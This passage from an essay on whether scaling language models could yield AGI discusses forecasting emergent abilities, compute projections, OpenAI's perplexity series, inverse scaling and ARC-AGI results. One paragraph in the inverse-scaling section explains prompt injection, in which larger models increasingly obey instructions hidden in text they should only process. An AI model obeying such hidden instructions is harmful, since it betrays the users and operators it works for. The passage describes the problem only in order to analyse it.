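The second formula describes an S-shaped curve. If the odds of success grow tenfold with each unit of capability, for example, the success rate goes from 1 per cent to 9, 50 and 91. Someone with three or four models from one family might see a jump, but dozens of models from many families fill in the curve. Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed such curves, and that the curves could be predicted using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters.

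"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, using a curve fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is not quite a forecast of an untrained model, because the curve takes GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks as input, and nobody has those scores until GPT-4 exists. A forecaster could first extrapolate the ordinary scores from compute, since they rise steadily within a model family, but the forecast would then include the errors of both steps. The forecaster would also need a record of how efficiently that family turns compute into capability, which a new training method could change.

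Such a curve can predict a new ability only if some models have started to succeed at the task. If every available model scores at chance, the data fit a curve that rises soon, one that rises much later and one that never rises.

### Using fine-tuning to see an ability early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this harder case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuning lets weaker models score above chance, and that with more examples, even weaker models can do so. They used this pattern to predict when a model would succeed with only a few examples in its prompt.

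1. They took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model called OpenLLaMA, each with a different loss. Prompted with a few examples, these models did no better, or barely better, than guessing.
2. They fine-tuned the checkpoints on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data *D*, they fitted a line that is flat until the loss *L* falls to some value *E* and then rises. *E* is the point of emergence.
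4. They fitted a formula for how this point moves with the amount of data, *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)<sup>α</sup> + *c*.
5. They extended the formula down to the handful of examples in a prompt, and compared the predicted point with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA). On all four, the prediction was within 0.1 of the loss at which larger models began to improve. They then removed the better checkpoints to see how early they could have made the prediction. The first models to succeed used 4.3 times as much compute as the models needed for the prediction on MMLU, 3.9 times as much on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

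These leads are short, and the margin of 0.1 is large when measured in compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, lowering a loss from 2 to 1.9 takes nearly three times the compute, so a forecast could count as successful even if its error in compute exceeded the lead on CommonsenseQA. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1, but on GSM8K one forecast failed even though another that used weaker models succeeded. Snell and colleagues attribute this to noise.

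They also tried APPS, a set of programming problems that were nearly impossible for the models they had. LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved 0.16 per cent of them at the first attempt. From the effects of fine-tuning, they predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, and probably somewhere between 250 and 500 billion. They could not check this because no LLaMA 2 model of that size existed.

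Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead with the thousandfold lead for GPT-4. The GPT-4 forecast was easier because the small models could already solve the problems. Their method also needs examples of the task to train on, and they suspect it may work less well when an agent has to combine many skills. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that further training would have brought anyway, or it might just bring out an ability the model already had.

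### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Three of the benchmarks that Snell and colleagues used have fixed answer options, a common format in AI research. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that the wrong answers make performance on such tests hard to forecast, although the loss on the correct answer falls smoothly and the model only has to choose a letter or phrase.

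Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. We therefore can't predict the score from the probability of the correct answer alone.

A larger model can get a question wrong that a smaller model got right, even if it gives the correct option a higher probability. A small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.02 and its closest rival 0.01, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model that has learned what an answer should look like might give them 0.2 and 0.3, so it picks the rival even though the correct option has become ten times more probable.

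Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40 per cent. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the share further.

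The Brier score is continuous, but it didn't help because it too depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Schaeffer's earlier remedy of choosing a smoother metric is therefore not enough to make these tests predictable. Averaging over many questions doesn't help either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the model's answer, depending on how close each was to the correct option, and there is no reason for these effects to cancel out.

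In principle, a forecaster could fit a separate trend to every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone could extrapolate these trends accurately. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which is encouraging, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

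### How often the trends hold

A forecasting method may work well on the tasks its inventors chose and poorly on others. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of several sizes on several collections of text. On 18 tasks (39 per cent), scores improved smoothly enough that a simple formula based on loss fit them well. On the other 28, scores jumped, changed direction, varied too noisily, showed no clear trend or fell as the models improved.

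The same task could also give different results in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in another group's. The studies differed in details such as architecture, prompt wording and the number of answer options. The text used to measure loss also made a difference. On CoQA, one training dataset looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

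The 39 per cent is the share of one set of tasks on which the formula fitted well, not a success rate for forecasts of new models. Some of the failures may come from the experiments. For instance, a reading test called BoolQ showed no trend in one of the two studies because the models' losses were too close together, but it showed one in the other study, where the losses covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues say that scaling laws for tasks are unreliable under current practice, and that better techniques may fix this.

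In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues show that better tuning can make scaling laws for loss hold even in tiny models. But they still regard scaling laws for particular tasks as unreliable. They cite the 39 per cent figure and did not make a new count.

Developers rely on Du and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities at the same loss. Later work extended this finding to different architectures. A developer can therefore judge that a design with a lower loss is better without knowing what the larger model will be able to do. The pattern fails if the training data change, and developers often change their data.

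### Can the strong scaling hypothesis fail a test?

These results are relevant to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument that the strong scaling hypothesis cannot be falsified. They treat emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable. If unpredictability is part of the hypothesis, they argue, it makes little testable claim beyond the idea that larger models may gain new abilities. No observation could refute that idea, because if one model gains nothing, a larger one still might. They contrast this with cognitive science, where researchers propose falsifiable explanations for abilities that people are known to have.

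The forecasts above avoid this problem by naming a task and a scale. If OpenLLaMA had stayed at chance on MMLU well past the predicted loss, Snell and colleagues' forecast would have been wrong. Claims about individual new abilities can therefore be falsifiable. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions before running experiments, and both OpenAI and Ruan and colleagues did so.

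Still, a failed forecast would count against the fitted curve, and a believer in scaling could reply that the ability needs more compute or that a different one will appear. A successful forecast also creates a problem, because the predicted ability is no longer unpredictable and so, on this definition, no longer emergent. The sensible response is to drop unpredictability from the hypothesis, since Dung's definition of AGI doesn't require it.

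The weak hypothesis is also harder to falsify than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest. They say it would fail if loss stopped falling as compute increased. But when no scaling law appears, Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to suspect the hyperparameters, the model or the code. They have good reason to, because they saw a law appear only after hundreds of training runs. To keep the hypothesis testable, researchers need a separate way to check whether they have tuned a model properly. The 2026 paper offers one based on how losses are distributed across many randomly configured runs.

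Measurement is a more serious obstacle for the abilities that AGI requires. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite reports that GPT-4 had an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is evidence that the tests measure a common ability. The models' results don't show this pattern, so their IQ scores may mean very little. A forecaster could predict such a score exactly and still not know whether the model would be any good at research.

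### Would anyone see AGI coming?

Schaeffer drew a much more confident conclusion from his 2023 work on metrics. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quotes him as saying of AGI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". He reasons that abilities improve steadily under a fair metric, so nobody should create AGI by accident.

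A system that surpassed people in virtually all capacities would probably have predecessors that surpassed them in many, and broad averages are easier to forecast than single tasks. But a system could have a high average and still not meet Dung's definition of AGI, for example if it were far above people in most capacities but hopeless at long-range planning. The date of AGI therefore depends on the capacities that improve last, and each of those is a single task or a small group of tasks.

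A smooth curve is also easier to find after the larger model has been trained, but a forecaster has to know beforehand which metric will improve smoothly. A year after the Stanford article, Schaeffer and colleagues explained why performance remained hard to predict even on well-known multiple-choice tests.

Even if Schaeffer is right and people will see AGI coming a few years ahead, which would be very useful to governments, that would not help anyone rule it out for the rest of the century. If no warning signs appeared in one decade, we could infer something about the next few years but little about the 2070s.

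Current methods can rule out some narrower possibilities. If the APPS forecast is sound, we can be fairly confident that a LLaMA 2 model with 100 billion parameters would still fail almost all APPS problems. The forecast applies only to models trained in the same way on the same data. Snell and colleagues mention reports that Meta had not optimised LLaMA 2's data for code, so a developer might reach the same ability with a much smaller model just by choosing better data.

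Ruling out AGI by 2100 would require forecasts over a far greater range of compute. Dung projects that training compute will grow by ten orders of magnitude. The forecast of GPT-4's programming ability covered three orders of magnitude, for problems that small models could sometimes solve, and the best forecast based on fine-tuning covered about 0.6. A forecaster would also need a valid test for at least one capacity that AGI requires, and a reason to think that no amount of compute available this century would produce that capacity. Even then, the forecast would rule out only AGI reached by scaling, because nobody can extrapolate from small models built with a method that does not exist yet.

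## How much further can scaling go this century?

Dung's figure of ten orders of magnitude comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined by its effect on the economy rather than by its cognitive capacities. She compared the compute such a system would need with the compute developers will be able to afford. She estimated the compute needed using six "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs and the computation all animal brains performed during evolution. The research institute Epoch AI notes that she gave a 10 per cent probability to all the anchors being much too low.

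Dung relies only on the second quantity, the supply of compute. Someone who finds the anchors absurd can therefore still accept his premise.

### Cotra's projection

For the years from 2025 to 2100, Cotra's supply estimate uses these inputs:

- In 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP and the most expensive training run costs $1 billion, so that run uses 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.
- The price of computation halves every two and a half years until a dollar buys 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 2.5 million times as much as in 2025.
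- Spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the GDP of the leading economy, which grows by 3 per cent a year.

The US economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3 per cent growth it would produce about $220 trillion in 2100, and 1 per cent of that is $2.2 trillion, or 2,200 times the 2025 budget. Multiplying the two improvements gives

$$2.5 \times 10^{6} \times 2.2 \times 10^{3} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{9}$$

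which is just under ten orders of magnitude. Most of the early growth comes from spending, which reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s. After that, cheaper hardware does nearly all the work until it reaches its own ceiling in the late 2070s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with what happened between 2020 and 2025, using figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI. She came close on spending and on the price of computation, but she left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She expected an improvement of about 30 per cent a year, but it was about 200 per cent, which means each unit of compute became about three times as useful every year.

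Cotra's estimate rested mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 the best network needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. But measured progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones, and by then AlexNet's level of performance was easy to reach. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. The error had a large effect on the forecast. A 2023 update of her model by Tom Davidson put the median date for AGI at 2043, and Crox got 2030 when he replaced its inputs with Epoch AI's. Cotra's original model had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at less than 10 per cent. Astral Codex Ten cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought the model's forecast was too certain because it used fixed numbers instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency.

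Training compute has also grown faster than Cotra's inputs imply for the years after 2025, which start at a little under twofold growth a year. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs recently grew about fivefold a year, and Crox's comparison uses 3.6-fold. Growing by ten orders of magnitude would take about 14 years at the fivefold rate and about 18 at the 3.6-fold rate. So either growth must slow down long before 2100, or training compute will far exceed her projection.

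### Money, power, chips and text

Growth in training compute will almost certainly slow, partly because of cost. If computation gets cheaper at the rate Cotra assumed, increasing compute fivefold a year requires spending to rise 3.8-fold a year. A budget of $1 billion would then pass 1 per cent of US GDP in a little over four years. Longer training runs can provide some of the growth, but developers can't keep lengthening them. Once spending can rise no faster than the economy, compute can grow only through cheaper computation and a larger economy, about 1.36-fold a year on Cotra's inputs.

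The total compute available in 2100 depends on the price of computation and the budget at that time, so a fast start makes compute available sooner without changing that total. Rapid growth in the 2020s is therefore weak evidence about how much compute will exist at the end of the century.

One informal projection is that developers will train the models of 2028 to 2030 on systems that draw about 2 gigawatts. These models might use 900 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, compared with 8 to 15 times for models trained on 2024 hardware. That implies growth well below fivefold a year. In this projection, growth then slows further unless an AI company earns around a trillion dollars a year. With that revenue, there could be one more increase of similar size, but it might not come until the mid-2030s because chip factories would need years to expand.

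Electricity supply sets a more distant limit. The world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3,500 gigawatts, so a 2-gigawatt system could grow less than 2,000-fold before it used all of today's supply. Further growth would need new power stations or more efficient chips. Cotra's final price of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per dollar assumes much more efficient chips. If electricity costs five cents a kilowatt-hour and is the only cost of computing, a dollar buys 72 million joules. Performing 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with that energy would take a chip about 10,000 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023. Even with such chips, a $2.2 trillion run would use 44,000 terawatt-hours, more than the world now generates in a year. A much richer world could perhaps supply that much electricity, but nobody knows how to build the chips.

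The blogger nost once objected that Cotra's model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Astral Codex Ten replies that AGI now seems likely to arrive before the trend breaks down, so the objection never mattered much. That may be a good defence of a forecast for the 2030s, but the objection is stronger against Dung's premise, because cheaper hardware supplies more than six of the ten orders of magnitude.

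Text may run short sooner than electricity. Because training data should grow in step with model size, each hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. Extending Chinchilla's proportions to Cotra's figure for 2100 gives a model trained on nearly 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> tokens. Eight billion people each speaking 16,000 words a day would take more than forty years to say that much. Developers could add video and sensor data, or have models generate text themselves, but pretraining on human writing cannot scale up by ten orders of magnitude. Extra compute would still lower the loss with less text than Chinchilla's proportions call for, but by a smaller amount.

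### What the compute would buy

Even if all the compute becomes available, it will bring diminishing returns. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law (exponent 0.05), ten orders of magnitude more compute would cut the loss to about a third of its starting value (10<sup>−0.5</sup> ≈ 0.32). The law includes no minimum loss, so this reduction can apply at most to the part of the loss that training can remove.

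The Chinchilla formula, which does have a floor *E*, gives a different answer. If developers divide compute between parameters and data in the best way, the excess over *E* falls with an exponent of

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28} \approx 0.154$$

The table applies both laws to three possible futures for hardware, all with Cotra's growth in spending and enough data.

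| Improvement in FLOP per dollar by 2100 | Growth in training compute | Loss remaining (Kaplan) | Excess over *E* remaining (Chinchilla) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200-fold | 68% | 31% |
| 1,000-fold | 2.2 million-fold | 48% | 11% |
| 2.5 million-fold (Cotra) | 5.5 billion-fold | 33% | 3% |

Under the Chinchilla formula, Cotra's compute would bring a model very close to the best possible predictor of its training text, but under Kaplan's law the model would still be far from it. Both laws were fitted to experiments that used far less compute, so those experiments can't show which law is right at this scale.

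The philosopher Toby Ord has drawn attention to the cost of each gain. Under Kaplan's law, cutting the loss by 5 per cent ten times in a row, which leaves 60 per cent of the original loss, takes about 28,000 times the compute. At constant prices, a developer that started with a $1 billion run would end with one costing about as much as the annual GDP of the United States.

The most important reply is that algorithms are becoming more efficient. If methods keep getting three times as efficient every year, nine or ten years of progress would achieve all ten cuts without a larger budget. This rate can't last for the century either, since threefold a year until 2100 comes to nearly 36 orders of magnitude. But even a few more years of it would have the same effect as several orders of magnitude more hardware. Cotra's figure of ten orders of magnitude therefore understates what developers will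 be able to train, because it counts only arithmetic operations and not how well developers use them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection, that no law guarantees scaling will keep producing new abilities. The record of forecasting supports them. They also expected developers to run short of good text and customers to prefer smaller, cheaper models. Scaling could continue even if customers prefer cheaper models, because developers can use a large model to train a smaller one.

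Small reductions in loss may still matter a great deal. Lowering the average loss by 0.01 per token multiplies the probability of a 1,000-token text, which could be a proof or a program, by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, if the improvement applies evenly to its tokens. So performance on long pieces of work could change greatly even when the loss curve is nearly flat, as Gwern supposed in 2020. Only measurement can show whether it does, and the companies that train the largest models used to keep the relevant measurements private.

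### OpenAI's perplexity series

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's base models, which have only been pretrained. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A later model scored about 0.76 and began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI's staff had been giving its predecessors for more than a year.

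If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 40 for GPT-4 and 47 for the model that did well at mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 per cent, though he does not know what they will be. With Kaplan's exponent and no improvement in methods, cutting the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take only about seven times the compute. Nobody has shown that this exponent applies to OpenAI's code, and the reduction would take more compute if the loss is already close to its floor.

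The losses fell unevenly. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and became steep in 2026. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems automating the work. Since better methods and more compute both lower the loss, the series does not show how much of the fall came from scale.

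Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Developers may be training recent models on more code, which would improve their scores on a codebase without making them better at anything else. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, after GPT-4, and that alone changes the loss per token. thezvi doubts that the shape is an artefact but thinks it possible. Comparisons between companies are even harder. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, only because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Google DeepMind researchers also say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

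The more serious doubt about the argument from scaling is whether lower loss leads to new abilities. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, and he says it was not clear beforehand that the abilities would appear at those losses. thezvi asks whether the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics at all, since OpenAI's other methods were also improving. The series is suggestive evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis from the company best placed to know. But the hypothesis requires abilities to follow loss when other methods stay fixed, and OpenAI did not keep them fixed.

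### Gains from outside pretraining

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models improved greatly while their base models barely got better at predicting code. Much of the improvement came from two other uses of compute, reinforcement learning and run-time computation. In reinforcement learning, a trained model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Run-time computation is the work a model does when someone uses it, and it increases when the model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. Pachocki grants that such reasoning leaves perplexity unchanged even though it greatly increases what a model can do.

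The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, roughly measures these gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which use both methods. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improve by 6 points a year. The best score among reasoning models rose 13 points in eleven months, from 136.6 for o1-mini to 150.0 for GPT-5.

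These comparisons do not hold pretraining fixed, since reasoning models may also have better base models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two. He took 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well their base models predicted text written after all of them had been trained. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date:

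$$\text{score} \approx a + b \cdot \text{log-perplexity} + c \cdot \text{date}$$

The coefficient *c*, the yearly gain among models whose base models predict equally well, was 6.9 points. The best public reasoning models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress (between 35 and 75 per cent) did not depend on better prediction. The result was similar for code and web text, which weakens the worry about OpenAI's choice of test. But it covers only 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure that it applies to the leading private models, especially if pretraining stopped and developers had only the other methods left.

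Reinforcement learning and run-time computation have limits of their own. Pretraining provides a correction for every token, whereas an attempt in reinforcement learning may run to thousands of tokens and be graded only as right or wrong, which gives at most one bit of information. Ord has argued that this makes reinforcement learning a very inefficient use of compute. With run-time computation, if a model needs a hundred times as many tokens to reach a good answer, someone has to pay for them with every question, whereas a developer pays for training once. Both methods also need the same chips and power stations as pretraining.

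Dung's definition of scale covers reinforcement learning, which adds to training compute, but not run-time computation. His allowance for moderate adjustments to current methods could cover both, but his evidence that scale improves nearly everything came from the years of GPT-1 to GPT-4, when most of the compute went into pretraining. Neither Kaplan's law nor the Chinchilla formula applies to the newer methods. If scaling includes every helpful use of compute, the success of reasoning models supports his ambitious conclusion only in the loose sense that spending more on AI has kept improving it.

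Shortages of text or money might stop pretraining in the 2030s, and the price of hardware might never fall close to the final price in Cotra's forecast. Neither would be enough to rule out AGI this century, because OpenAI's models kept improving for almost three years while the loss of its base models hardly changed.

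## Are there abilities that scaling cannot supply?

Dung claims that nobody has identified an important capacity that does not improve with scale. Some critics have looked for tasks on which larger models do worse. Others have named ingredients of intelligence that they think scaling cannot provide.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that they received 99 submissions and gave prizes to eleven, which they had tested on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind covering five orders of magnitude in training compute. People had little trouble with the tasks and agreed with the intended answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

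One winning task was Hindsight Neglect. Scores on it had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 did well. In one question, David has a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5, and the model is asked whether he made the right decision. The correct answer is no, because the bet loses about $47 on average. But the prompt first gives ten examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model could have learned from them to judge a bet by its result instead of its average payoff.

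*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On Hindsight Neglect, the model with 1 billion parameters scored 46.7 per cent, about chance level. The 8-billion model scored 20.0, the 62-billion model 44.8 and the 540-billion model 88.3. Results only up to 8 billion parameters would have suggested that scaling makes performance on this task worse. The paper tentatively suggests that the task contains an easier distractor, judging by the result. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium ones do the distractor, and large ones work out the odds.

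Six of the eleven tasks followed this U-shape, one improved throughout and four kept getting worse. But "U-shaped" is a generous label, since the largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six. McKenzie and colleagues question the label for three of the other four. One of these is Memo Trap, in which a model has to end a famous phrase with the wrong word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". GPT-4 did worse on it than every GPT-3 model.

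Redefine is one of the four tasks on which scores kept falling. A model might read that π now means 462 and then have to give the first digit of π. PaLM's score fell from 71.5 per cent to 44.1 as the model grew, apparently because larger models are more likely to use the meanings they learned in training. But when Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, every size scored between 64 and 70 per cent, so the large model was able to do the task about as well as the small one.

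Later models do much better on many of these tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on nine of them. All three scored above 98 per cent on a logic task that most of the larger models in the contest had failed, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect. These models differ from the earlier ones in training as well as size, so the improvement can't be attributed to scale alone.

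A more recent example is weaker than it looks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, out of 1,485 from five standard benchmarks, on which larger models do worse than small ones. Small models get 66.1 per cent of them right and large models 41.5 per cent. But these problems were selected because large models did worse on them, so some of the gap must be luck.

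Most of this doesn't count against Dung's claim, which concerns *important* capacities. The contest's organisers awarded no first or second prizes, partly because no task showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world. The best candidate for an exception is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text that it should only process. Models improved at resisting this up to about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and then got worse, since a model better at following instructions also follows the hidden ones. McKenzie and colleagues expect the problem to persist with scale, but think that developers could reduce it by marking which parts of a prompt are instructions, which would be a change of method rather than more scaling.

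### Learning from little data

A more fundamental objection is that these systems learn too slowly to count as intelligent. The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They compared a DeepMind network that had practised each Atari game for about 924 hours with a professional player who had practised each for two hours. In their view, people learn faster because they already understand objects, causes and other people's goals.

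Yarrow Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) repeats the comparison with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar studied human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times faster. Bouchard argues that more data can't close such a gap because the data don't exist for most skills. For example, psychotherapy sessions are confidential, and few people film obscure factory tools in use.

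Dung replies that nobody knows how to compare a model's training data fairly with what a child takes in, and that a trained model learns new tasks quickly from a few examples. The second point is stronger, because most of Bouchard's objection would not apply to a system that needs an enormous amount of data once and then learns new things quickly. To find out whether current models are like that, we need to test them on tasks they weren't trained on.

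### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed such a test in 2019. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, because a developer can train a system to do well at almost any fixed task, given enough data. In his test, ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

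The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent. Comparing the two scores exaggerates the improvement, because the competition tightly limited the computation entrants could use.

ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved for AI in half a year. At its launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100 per cent and the best AI 0.26 per cent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the conditions. Two months later, GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72. Cheaper models remained far behind. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent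 on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

The human figure means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person solves them all efficiently. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

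ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most direct evidence about learning from little data. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. Under the test conditions where it did better, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect.

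This count leaves out everything Astra learned in training, so it doesn't address Lake's complaint about the total amount of experience. But it is evidence against the claim that a model trained on huge amounts of data can't then learn something new from a little. That evidence comes only from small games with fixed rules and definite goals, though, and a developer could have trained a model on similar ones (25 are public). ARC Prize says that solving the test is not proof of AGI.

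### Two scores for one model

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that show a model the game, pass on its moves and control what it can see of earlier turns. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and, when the record gets too long, compresses it instead of cutting off the oldest part.

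The choice of harness affects the score more than the amount of reasoning does. With the Standard harness and the most reasoning, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and cost about $26,000 to run. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7 per cent for about $23,500. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every time, and it scored 13.3 per cent. With its reasoning retained and the record compressed, it scored 38.3 per cent and produced a sixth as much text. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent therefore uses scores from two different tests.

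The 99.9 score is fairer for judging whether a system meets Dung's definition of AGI, because that definition is about what a system can do with its memory included, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The lower score is better evidence of whether a model can decide for itself what is worth recording. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games under the conditions that produced the lower score.

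These results also bear on continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. Bouchard considers this a basic defect, and gives the example of top StarCraft players who apparently played AlphaStar repeatedly until they learned to beat it. AlphaStar might win a best-of-five match, but a person who played it a hundred times in a month would adapt to its play, while the program would learn nothing from those games.

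Dung does not discuss continual learning separately, and his closest reply is his point about few-shot learning. The harness results partly support him, because they show that a system can build on its experience for the length of a game without changing its parameters. But a new employee builds on experience for years, and no ARC-AGI game tests that. Longer records, better summaries or regular retraining might let a system do the same, but making the model larger does not provide any of these.

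### Combining parts and finding causes

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since before ChatGPT that neural networks learn associations but do not distinguish causes from correlations or reliably combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice", while a network may need training on many such phrases.

Some research on inverse scaling supports him. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on more text were worse at using new words in unfamiliar contexts. In another, researchers swapped the meanings of two built-in Python functions, and larger models wrote worse code than smaller ones. In both cases, more exposure to the usual pattern seems to have made it harder for the models to handle an unusual one.

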